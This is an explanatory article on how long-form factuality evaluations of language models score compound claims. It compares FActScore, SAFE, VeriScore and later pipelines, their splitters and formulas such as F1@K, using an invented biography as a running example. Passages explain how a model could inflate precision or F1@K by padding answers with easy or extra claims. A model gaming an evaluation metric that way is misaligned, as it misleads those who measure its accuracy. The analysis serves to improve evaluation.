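# Scoring Compound Claims in Long-Form Factuality Evaluation of Language Models

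## What are compound claims, and what is a factuality score meant to measure?

Factuality evaluation measures how much of what a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a request) writes is true. Short answers are fairly easy to mark. If the question is the capital of France, someone can compare the reply with the right answer and mark it correct or incorrect. An answer of a paragraph or more is harder to mark because it makes many statements, often some true and some false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial models for biographies and found between 26 and 41 separate pieces of information in the average answer. The average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of its sentences combined pieces that Wikipedia supports with pieces that it does not.

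An evaluator can split such an answer into small statements and count the true ones, which Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, describe as the dominant approach. Or the evaluator can give the whole answer one grade. Both methods run into difficulty when the statements lean on one another, as they do in this invented answer about a person who does not exist:

> Ada Holm was born in Bergen in 1931. She won the Lindqvist Prize for her research on glaciers and used the prize money to found an institute in Tromsø.

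Suppose that Holm did everything in this answer except win the prize. She studied glaciers and founded the institute, but with money from another source. A checker might draw up the following list.

| | Claim | Verdict | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Holm was born in Bergen. | True | |
| 2 | She was born in 1931. | True | |
| 3 | She won the Lindqvist Prize. | False | |
| 4 | The prize was for her research on glaciers. | False | Claim 3 |
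| 5 | She founded an institute in Tromsø. | True | |
| 6 | She paid for the institute with the prize money. | False | Claim 3 |

Half the list is false, although the answer seems to get only one thing wrong.

### Atomic and compound claims

A claim is a statement in an answer that can be true or false. This excludes advice, rhetorical questions and matters of taste, but in practice it covers most of an informative answer. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), annotators classed 2,484 of the 2,907 sentences in 500 Chinese answers as factual. Those sentences yielded 4,956 claims, or about ten per answer.

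An atomic claim, also called an atomic fact, is a claim meant to carry one piece of information. What counts as one piece is contentious, as Zhang and colleagues admit. They draw on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, a philosophy that analyses complex statements into simple ones, to propose four conditions. An atomic claim should be impossible to break down further without losing meaning, hold enough information to stay unambiguous and consistent with the original, state a fact worth checking, and be possible to judge without the surrounding text.

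One sentence may not always be able to meet all four criteria. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that puts the population of France at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. Making this claim indivisible would mean cutting the year and the exclusion, since each is a further piece of information, but the claim would then depend on context, since nobody can check a population figure without knowing the date and the territory. If the checker keeps everything together, a wrong year makes the whole claim false even if the figure is correct.

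Claim 4 about Ada Holm has a similar problem. "The prize was for her research on glaciers" makes no sense to someone who has not read the rest. The usual remedy is decontextualisation, rewriting a claim so that a checker can understand it alone. Claim 4 becomes "Ada Holm won the Lindqvist Prize for her research on glaciers." But this version contains claim 3, so it still depends on claim 3 being true.

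A compound claim is a passage that asserts several claims, some of which depend on others. A sentence whose claims are independent doesn't qualify. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France and was the most visited city of 2019. Either claim could be true if the other were false. The second sentence about Holm does qualify, because if there was no prize, there was no reason for it and no prize money. Claim 3 is the parent claim, and claims 4 and 6 are its dependent claims. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) represents such relations as a graph, in which each claim is a point and an arrow runs from a parent to each claim that depends on it. For Holm, arrows would run from claim 3 to claims 4 and 6, and from claim 5 to claim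 6, which depends on there being an institute as well as a prize.

### Truth, support and the two kinds of score

*Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes standards for AI systems, takes the common-sense view that a claim is true if it agrees with the world, so "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Truth differs from honesty, since an honest system asserts only what it believes and may be mistaken. A checker cannot compare a claim with the world directly, so Min and colleagues ask whether a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia, supports it. *FactCorrector* (2026) counts a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source backs it beyond debate, and as unsupported otherwise.

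A claim can be true even if the chosen source does not support it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims by ChatGPT about little-known people, all without support in Wikipedia, and searched the rest of the web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the unsupported claims were not just facts that Wikipedia had left out. The source can also be wrong, so a supported claim may be false. One Wikipedia page credited the film *Kick* with several awards for a debut director, while a table on Wikipedia listed one.

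"Unsupported" also covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it has no information on. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) labels these "contradicted" and "not enough information". An encyclopedia article with a full list of Holm's prizes would contradict claim 3, whereas one that covered nothing after her birth would neither support nor contradict it. The facts in the example are stipulated, so "true" and "false" can have their ordinary meaning.

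Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports:

factual precision = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which averages this share over only the prompts that a model answers. It gives every claim the same weight, so Holm's birthplace counts as much as her prize. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates this equal-weight assumption.

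A holistic grade is one verdict or score for the whole answer. A common way to obtain one, described in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), is to prompt a language model to score the entire text. A stricter version is the all-correct rule, under which an answer passes only if the evidence supports every claim in it. Min and colleagues object that this rule discards too much information. In their opening example, one answer has a precision of 66.7% and another has 10.0%, but both score zero under the rule.

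### Four ways in which claims depend on each other

Some claims presuppose others. On a definition that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Presupposition*, 2011). The usual test is to deny the sentence and check whether it still implies the other. "Holm did not use the prize money to found an institute" still suggests that there was prize money. Phrases of the form "the so-and-so", verbs like "know" and "stop", and clauses with "before" or "after" all introduce presuppositions, so almost any paragraph will contain some. A claim can also build on another more loosely, by adding a detail. When Min and colleagues' annotators found no support for the claim that Ylona Garcia had appeared in a certain programme, they marked the next claim, that the programme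 was a television show, as "irrelevant" without checking it.

Claims also depend on each other when readers take them to be about the same person or thing. The "she" in the second sentence about Holm refers back to the first, and a reader assumes that one woman did all of it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The result combined the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, with the other man's year of death, 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim about one of the two men, but the paragraph describes a man who never existed. No claim here is the parent of another, and the error comes from combining them as facts about one person. *Truthful AI* had already recommended judging each claim in the context of the earlier ones, partly because context affects how a reader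 interprets it.

The order of claims, or the words that connect them, can imply something that no single claim states. The philosopher H. P. Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies, which he called an implicature. *Conversational Implicature* gives the example "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married", which suggests that love came first but, on Grice's account, would be true even if it came after the wedding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains that Grice traced such inferences to a general expectation that speakers cooperate, which includes putting things in an orderly way. Readers also infer causes. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) considers a man who "had a fight" with a woman "and decided to break up with her". Most readers will conclude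 that the fight contributed to the decision. If he had made up his mind before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though its literal claims are correct.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can easily lose this kind of dependence. Suppose Holm had won the prize after all, but ten years after founding the institute with other money. "She won the Lindqvist Prize and founded an institute" would then split into two true claims, neither of which contains the sentence's false suggestion that the prize came first. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that a way of splitting claims may preserve truth without preserving what the text implies, and that none of the work it reviewed offers a criterion that guarantees splitting will preserve even truth.

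The remaining kind of dependence is statistical. Claims 1 and 2, on Holm's birthplace and birth year, are logically unconnected, but a model whose training data contained a lot about Holm will probably get both right, and a model that is guessing may well get both wrong. Consistent with this, Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so the verdict on one claim in a biography gives some indication of the verdicts on the others. Precision also fell over the course of an answer. They suggest this is because later claims tend to concern less widely reported facts and because early errors lead to further ones.

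### One error or three?

Whether the answer about Holm contains one error or three depends partly on a dispute about sentences like "The King of France is bald". Russell held in 1905 that such a sentence is false, because it includes the false claim that there is a king of France. Strawson replied in 1950 that it can be neither true nor false. The table above follows Russell and counts "She paid for the institute with the prize money" as false. On Strawson's view, claim 3 is false and the two claims that presuppose it are neither true nor false, so the answer contains one error.

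Min and colleagues' study has elements of both views. The label "irrelevant" is close to Strawson's, since it withholds a verdict from claims that build on an unsupported one. (Annotators also used it for off-topic claims, but these were rare in ChatGPT's answers.) The score is closer to Russell's view. For ChatGPT, the shares were 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. These figures give the published score of 58.3% only if the irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. Removing them would raise the score by about six percentage points, to about 64.5%.

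Each side also has practical reasons. A developer who wants to know how many things the model got wrong should probably count one error, because the mistake about the prize led to the other two, and correcting it would remove all three. But someone writing a history of Arctic research funding might repeat only claim 6 from the answer, and for that person it is an error in its own right. The all-correct rule avoids the dispute, since claim 3 is enough to fail the answer.

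### What a score may have to answer

*Truthful AI* points out that an evaluator can count falsehoods per claim, per word, per question answered or per conversation. These rates measure different things, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

Factual precision is the natural measure of how often a claim is wrong. Its known weakness, which *Truthful AI* also notes, is that a model can improve its score by adding obvious truths. Two extra sentences placing Bergen in Norway and Norway in Europe would raise the precision of the Holm answer without correcting any of its false claims.

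A score meant to measure how often readers encounter an error has to count answers, not claims. *EvoTrustRAG* counts a query as a failure when the evidence contradicts or fails to establish at least one claim in the reply. This failure rate can differ greatly from the share of claims that are wrong. Suppose two models each write ten answers of ten claims, and each model makes ten false claims. If the first model makes all ten in a single answer and the second makes one in each answer, both are wrong in 10% of their claims, but readers encounter an error in only one of the first model's answers and in all ten of the second's.

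Deciding which model is more truthful is harder still. The comparison depends on the unit the evaluator chose, and it raises two further problems. First, models differ in how much they say. Min and colleagues estimated similar precision for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT about 37. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore separately measures factual recall, which is how much of the relevant information an answer covers. Second, a difference in scores may be due to chance. Claims about one topic tend to be right or wrong together, so two hundred claims from twenty answers usually provide less evidence than two hundred claims from two hundred answers. Designers of school exams face the same problem when several questions share a reading passage, a group that psychometricians call a testlet.

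## How does atomic-claim scoring work?

In atomic-claim scoring, a program splits a long answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, and drops claims that can't be checked or are irrelevant to the question. It then looks for evidence, judges each remaining claim against it, and averages the verdicts into a score. Language models carry out most of these steps, mainly because human annotators are expensive. Min and colleagues paid them about $4 per biography.

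Three methods established the approach to atomic-claim scoring. FActScore came first, in 2023. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Soon afterwards, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the approach to answers that mix facts with advice, opinion and other uncheckable material.

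Researchers still use these methods. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* to compare five ways of training models to make fewer false claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses both SAFE and VeriScore as baselines for a new method.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
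|---|---|---|---|
| Split | One sentence at a time | One sentence at a time | One sentence at a time, with its neighbours in view |
| Make self-contained | No such step | A separate model call rewrites each claim | Happens during splitting |
| Drop claims | Human annotators mark irrelevant claims; the automatic version keeps everything | A separate model call removes irrelevant claims | The splitter skips whatever is not verifiable |
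| Find evidence | Wikipedia passages | Google, five queries per claim by default | Google, one query per claim |
| Judge | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported or not |
| Average | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

### From an answer to a list of claims

FActScore prompts a language model to list the atomic claims in each sentence. It doesn't replace pronouns with names, so a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty yields the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." This does little harm if the program checks every claim against Flaherty's own Wikipedia page, since "his" can only mean him. Other references are harder to resolve. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film.

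SAFE splits a response into claims using FActScore's instructions. Because it searches the whole web, where an unexplained "his" is useless, it makes a second model call to replace vague references. A third call removes claims that aren't relevant to the question, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed claims worth checking. The extra calls are also slow. With GPT-4, 100 claims took 35 minutes when the program handled them one after another.

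VeriScore does all of this in one step. The splitting model receives the sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, which is usually enough to work out who "she" is. It is instructed to extract only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state and include the details of time, place or relation that identify it. For Ada Holm, FActScore might produce "She won the Lindqvist Prize" and SAFE might rewrite this as "Ada Holm won the Lindqvist Prize." VeriScore might keep the reason attached and produce "Ada Holm won the Lindqvist Prize for her research on glaciers."

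The restriction to verifiable claims matters most outside biographies. SAFE's splitter produced "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better", and counting such items can distort a score. Three raters who compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, they were told to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, and the test left out SAFE's relevance check, so it mainly confirms that VeriScore's splitter works as intended. The number of verifiable claims also varies by task. GPT-4 produced 2.3 per sentence when continuing non-fiction books and 0.03 when writing stories.

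### Evidence and verdicts

The automatic version of FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, places them before the claim, adds "True or False?", and checks whether the judging model assigns a higher probability to "True" or "False". One variant also hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how easily a model that draws on Wikipedia text can predict the hidden word. This variant accepts the claim only if it passes both tests.

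Min and colleagues found that the most accurate judge of single claims did not give the most accurate overall scores. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than a small Llama model with the second test, but most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that it accepted. It therefore put the precision of ChatGPT's own biographies at 65.1%, while human annotators had found 58.3%. The Llama variant made mistakes in both directions that nearly cancelled out, so its estimate was 58.7%. But the same variant's estimate was ten points too low for Perplexity AI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

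SAFE has a language model write search queries for each claim, read the results and decide whether they support the claim. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and collects the title, link and short text extract of up to ten results. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the results support every part of it, which is similar to applying the all-correct rule within each claim.

In a test of VeriScore, annotators judged 320 claims against the search results it had retrieved. They considered 55% supported and less than 3% contradicted. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, nearly always because the results did not mention some part of the claim. Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported" because contradictions were so rare. A low score from VeriScore therefore mostly means that the search failed to confirm claims, some of which will be true. Claims that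 join two facts are especially likely to go unconfirmed. One of their examples states that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned the stuffed tigers and the era together.

### From verdicts to a score

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is then

P = S ÷ T

FActScore stops here, which leaves an obvious loophole. A model that makes one safe claim and falls silent scores 100%. SAFE closes it by adding a form of recall:

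R = min(1, S ÷ K)

K is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. Measuring recall properly would mean knowing everything that a good answer should contain, and K replaces that knowledge with a simple count. The harmonic mean of the two is

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

with a score of zero if the evidence supports nothing. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an answer needs both to do well.

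The evaluator has to choose K. Song and colleagues set it separately for each kind of task, using the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. K was 11 for ordinary chatbot requests, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact. *FactAlign* (2024) used a K of 100 for LongFact answers, which it scored with SAFE after asking models for as much detail as possible.

The choice can change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose answer 1 makes 25 claims, 20 of them supported, and answer 2 makes 75, 45 of them supported.

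| | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | F1@20 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Answer 2 | 45 | 75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

At K = 20 both answers have full recall, so answer 1 scores higher because its precision is higher. At K = 64 recall is 20 ÷ 64, or 0.31, for answer 1 and 45 ÷ 64, or 0.70, for answer 2, so answer 2 scores higher. Answer 2 overtakes answer 1 at K = 29.

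A little algebra explains the reversal. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + K)

An unsupported claim only adds one to T. If K is large, this barely changes the denominator, and the score becomes close to a count of supported claims. Under the same formula, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Answer 1 scores 0.45 at K = 64, so adding any claim with a better than 22% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. If it added ten claims of which only three were supported, its precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.66, but its F1@64 would rise slightly, to 0.46. Once S reaches K, a new claim helps only if it is, roughly, more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer.

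Papers differ in how they compute F1@K. To compute recall, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, divide the number of all verifiable claims by K, whether or not the evidence supports them. At K = 64, Answer 2 would then have full recall and score 0.75 instead of 0.65, because its 30 unsupported claims would count toward K. *Only Say What You Know* describes K as the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues use the median number of all claims. For the two answers above, these medians are 32.5 and 50.

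Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, object to F1@K on two grounds. It never penalises padding once S has passed K, and K usually comes from the output of the same pipeline and models that it helps to score. They propose a different recall:

R = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

Here K′ is the number of claims that human annotators say a pipeline should extract from the answer, and γ controls how quickly the score falls as S moves away from K′ in either direction. This lowers the score of a pipeline that lists the same claim several times. But because K′ comes from the answer itself, a three-claim answer that is entirely true has perfect recall no matter how much it leaves out, so this recall does not seem to measure coverage.

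### Recall against a list of reference facts

A count also takes no account of which claims an answer makes. At K = 20, twenty true statements about the geography of Bergen would give a biography of Ada Holm full recall. The alternative is to draw up a list of facts that a good answer should contain and see how many of them appear:

R = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

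Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*VERIFACT*, 2025) built such lists for 1,096 questions. They argue that a fixed K overstates coverage for simple questions and understates it for complex ones. For 649 questions from real conversations with chatbots, they collected answers from four leading models, used their VeriFact pipeline to split the answers into claims and check them, and kept the supported claims, about 71 from each answer. For the other 447 questions, which came from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they took the claims from highly rated answers by people.

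This kind of recall can detect missing information. In one of their cases, Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English is not the official language of the United States, although official documents are in English. It replied that English is the most widely spoken language but that the country has no official one. Everything in the reply was correct, so its precision was 100%, but its recall was only 34% because it never explained why.

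The result depends heavily on who supplied the reference facts. GPT-4o covered 77% of those that came from models and 17% of those that came from Reddit. Liu and colleagues warn that the first figure may be inflated, because GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied the facts. But this is probably not the main reason for the gap, because Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model supplied none and still scored 67% and 17%. Models seem to choose much the same facts as each other, but different ones from those people choose. *Beyond Precision* extracts its reference facts from documents retrieved for the question, so recall depends on the search instead of on model answers.

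### How often the pipelines agree with people

SAFE's developers compared it with crowd workers. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), the two agreed on 72% of claims, and SAFE was right in 76% of a random sample of 100 disagreements. SAFE would be right about 93% of the time if both were right whenever they agreed, which is the most favourable assumption. The comparison used FActScore's biographies, and the annotators had to rely on set Wikipedia pages, so some of SAFE's advantage probably reflects access to more evidence rather than better judgement.

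Zhao and colleagues had three people check each of 786 claims from biographies, using anything on the internet, and treated the majority verdict as correct. They used these verdicts to test FActScore, SAFE and their own method, BAFE, which checks a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page does not support the claim.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
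|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worse mostly because it checked claims against a single Wikipedia page. Flaherty's entry, for instance, doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, although the film's own entry does. SAFE's five searches per claim returned many duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra text sometimes misled the judge. BAFE's five-point lead over SAFE may not hold elsewhere, because the team was testing its own method on a single kind of text. The gap between either method and FActScore is much larger and has a clear cause.

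For VeriScore, Amatya and colleagues had two of the paper's authors label 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of claims, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 78%. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This suggests that its precision figures are, if anything, too low, which fits the earlier finding that "unsupported" mostly means that a search did not confirm the claim.

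A checker can have a high agreement rate with people and still miss false claims. If 90% of claims are true, a program that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, therefore report what share of the claims that annotators marked as unsupported each pipeline accepted. On a benchmark of 400 human-labelled answers, SAFE accepted 66% of these claims, VeriScore 50% and FActScore 47%. These results are much less favourable than those of Amatya and colleagues, and the two are difficult to reconcile fully because the texts, the labelling and possibly the judging models differ. A developer relying on one of these pipelines should probably check a sample of its verdicts by hand, using the kind of text they plan to score.

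### What newer pipelines changed

Most work since 2024 has tried to reduce the time and computation that scoring takes. Rajendhran and colleagues found that for an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the claims. This takes about 100 seconds, which is slow for scoring thousands of answers or using the score as a training signal.

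VeriFastScore reverses the usual order by searching for each sentence of the answer before extracting any claims. A small model trained on VeriScore's output then takes all the search results and the whole answer, and returns a list of claims with verdicts in a single call. VeriFastScore runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for whole models. Agreement on individual claims is weaker. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave another 18% the opposite verdict, and missed 15%. It may therefore be good enough for ranking models but less suitable for identifying which sentence is wrong. These comparisons treat VeriScore's output as correct, so a high correlation includes agreement with VeriScore's mistakes.

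FaStFact, a pipeline by Wan and colleagues, saves effort by extracting claims from long stretches of text instead of single sentences. It also has the extracting model judge each claim immediately, and accepts that verdict without a search if the model's confidence is high enough. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which uses FaStFact to check summaries, sets that threshold at 99.5%. For the remaining claims, FaStFact downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, whereas earlier pipelines used extracts of about 24 words. It then selects the most relevant passages for the judge.

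In Wan and colleagues' own test, human annotation gave an average score of 0.792 on their version of F1@K, compared with 0.780 from FaStFact, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. FaStFact used about a ninth as much text processing as SAFE. FaStFact's average was close to the human one because larger errors on different types of text offset each other. It scored biographies higher than people did (0.677 versus 0.522) and open-ended questions and essays lower (0.774 versus 0.889).

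The EAVer system of Zheng and colleagues comes closest to treating claims as connected. It groups the claims in an answer by the person or thing they concern, searches once for each group it is unsure about, and writes a short note on the results for use in later verdicts. This reduces searches to about three per answer, compared with 16 for VeriFastScore, 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. EAVer was also the most accurate system in their tests, though it accepted 36% of the unsupported claims in the human-labelled benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 came second on that benchmark without searching, which suggests that the strength of the judging model matters at least as much as the number of searches.

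### The assumption behind the average

Even EAVer, which pools evidence, returns a separate verdict for each claim, and the score is still based on a count of those verdicts. Each verdict depends on one claim and its evidence, and changes an answer's precision by the same amount, 1 ÷ T. Min and colleagues state this equal weighting as one of three assumptions. The other two are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these satisfy the assumptions reasonably well.

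Claims have equal weight only within an answer. FActScore and VeriScore both compute a score for each answer and then average over answers, so a claim in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. In the worked example, each claim makes up 1/25 of the precision score for answer 1 but only 1/75 of the score for answer 2. The average of the two precisions is 0.70, whereas pooling all 100 claims gives 0.65.

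Judging each claim alone is convenient because a program can check hundreds of claims in any order and identify the ones that failed. But the verdict on one claim doesn't constrain the verdict on another, so the two can contradict each other. For example, the formula for precision allows a pipeline to mark as false the claim that Holm won the Lindqvist Prize, and mark as true the claim that she founded her institute with the prize money.

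## Does it matter how an answer is cut into claims?

An answer's precision depends on how many claims the splitter makes and what it puts in each one. In the list for Ada Holm, claim 4, "The prize was for her research on glaciers", was false because she never won the prize. But a splitter could reasonably have taken "She researched glaciers" from the same sentence instead, which is true and would have raised precision from 3/6 to 4/6. Other ways of splitting the answer change the score more.

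| Way of cutting the Holm answer | True claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Three long claims: her birth in Bergen in 1931, the prize for glacier research, the institute in Tromsø founded with the prize money | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| The original list | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| The original list, with claim 4 reworded as "She researched glaciers" | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| The reworded list, with the institute and its location as separate claims | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |

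The answer and the facts are the same in every row. Long claims score poorly here because one wrong detail makes the whole claim false. Cutting the answer into smaller claims separates the true details from the false ones, and most of the details in the Holm example happen to be true.

### Six splitters, one set of biographies

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real text in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They took the biographies Min and colleagues had collected, 500 from each of 12 language models, and changed only the splitter. Five of the six splitters were prompts for a GPT-3.5 model. The first was FActScore's own prompt, and the second combined FActScore's worked examples with a different instruction. The third came from WiCE, a dataset for checking Wikipedia sentences against the pages they cite. The fourth supplied a grammatical analysis of each sentence,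 and the fifth gave examples based on Russell's logical atomism. The sixth splitter was PredPatt, a program that splits sentences by their grammatical structure, after which a language model turns the fragments into full sentences.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-based examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
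| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

The Russell-based prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, yet both gave an average score of 33.0%. The average scores for all five prompts were within 2.3 points of each other. In these biographies, cutting answers into more claims didn't steadily raise or lower the average score, although the Holm table might suggest it would.

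PredPatt is the exception, and its main problem is inaccuracy. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Wikipedia is unlikely to support either claim. FActScore then counts these claims against the model that wrote the biography, although the errors came from PredPatt. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, which would remove most such errors.

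Scores for single models can also change more than the 12-model averages do. Switching from FActScore's prompt to WiCE's lowered Alpaca 65B's score from 46.9% to 42.8% but barely changed InstructGPT's, which went from 43.6% to 43.2%. That put InstructGPT ahead, though a lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. The reversal was clearer with PredPatt, where ChatGPT scored about a point above GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 led by 2.6 to 4.0 points with all five prompts.

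The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its instructions. The two prompts that shared FActScore's examples produced identical claims from the sentence about Nash, and nearly the same number of claims overall. Using one fixed example instead of seven added only 1.3 claims per biography and changed the score by less than a tenth of a point. The size of a claim in FActScore therefore depends largely on how Min and colleagues split a small set of sentences by hand.

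Wanner and colleagues propose comparing splitters by DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that are supported by the sentence they came from. The Russell-based prompt scored highest, at 42.3, and the WiCE prompt lowest, at 20.0. The examples in the Russell-based prompt break a sentence down until each claim either gives one thing a property or relates two things to each other. Wanner and colleagues argue that such small claims make errors easier to locate, and that the FActScore from the best splitter is the most reliable estimate of a text's precision.

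One weakness of DecompScore is that faithful repetition raises it. A splitter could list "Nash earned a degree", "Nash earned a bachelor's degree" and "Nash earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics" and receive credit for all three. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's splitter builds up claims this way and object that each new detail can then pass only if the repeated part is also supported, but DecompScore doesn't penalize it. A high DecompScore is therefore good evidence that a splitter is faithful and thorough, but weak evidence that it counts each piece of information once.

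The Russell-based prompt also doesn't guarantee independent claims. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held a theory similar to Russell's, wanted the simplest statements to be independent of each other. He later abandoned the theory, partly because statements such as "This spot is red" and "This spot is green" look simple but cannot both be true. Wanner and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the independence requirement and asking only that the original sentence makes each claim.

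### Which sentences contain a claim?

The differences grow when a splitter also selects what is worth checking. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* compares four extractors, all running on GPT-4o, on the same 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. The first is VeriScore's extractor, and the second consists of SAFE's splitting and rewriting steps. The third, DnD, splits sentences and makes the claims self-contained in one prompt. The fourth, Claimify, which the paper introduces, first removes unverifiable content and skips any sentence whose meaning cannot be determined from the context.

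| Extractor | Claims | Invalid claims | Sentences that yielded a claim | Claims per such sentence | Claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 0.03% | 40.4% | 2.85 | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 0.55% | 58.3% | 3.31 | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 2.25% | 98.7% | 3.78 | 96.6% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 0.77% | 96.5% | 4.64 | 89.1% |

Invalid claims include fragments such as "Yashoda suggested the playfully", questions, introductions to lists and bibliographic references. They are too rare to explain why DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore. The gap comes mainly from DnD using 2.4 times as many sentences, and partly from finer cutting, which produced 1.6 times as many claims from each sentence used. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences, so DnD and SAFE must have extracted claims from a lot of advice and opinion, while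 VeriScore skipped many sentences that contained facts.

A finer test in the same paper uses a model to break each sentence into elements, label each element as verifiable or not, and check which ones the extracted claims include. For example, from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor should keep the stars and stripes and leave out "iconic". VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable elements, compared with 87% for SAFE, 88% for Claimify and 92% for DnD. But DnD also explicitly included about 80% of the unverifiable elements and SAFE 74%, compared with 11% for Claimify and 3% for VeriScore.

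Claimify's developers designed this test, and GPT-4o did both the extraction and the labelling, so Claimify's lead may partly reflect the setup. The gap between VeriScore and the two less selective extractors is too wide for the setup to explain. That gap is also a reason to give less weight to the raters' preference for VeriScore's lists over SAFE's, because the raters' instructions favored leaving things out. A VeriScore precision of 90% may cover little more than half of an answer's checkable content, and a false statement in the rest would not affect the score.

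*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* does not use atomicity as a criterion, because splitting has no clear end. An extractor could split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim about each state, then go on to "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists". Each step makes the claim simpler and easier to support.

### Fitting the size of claims to the checker

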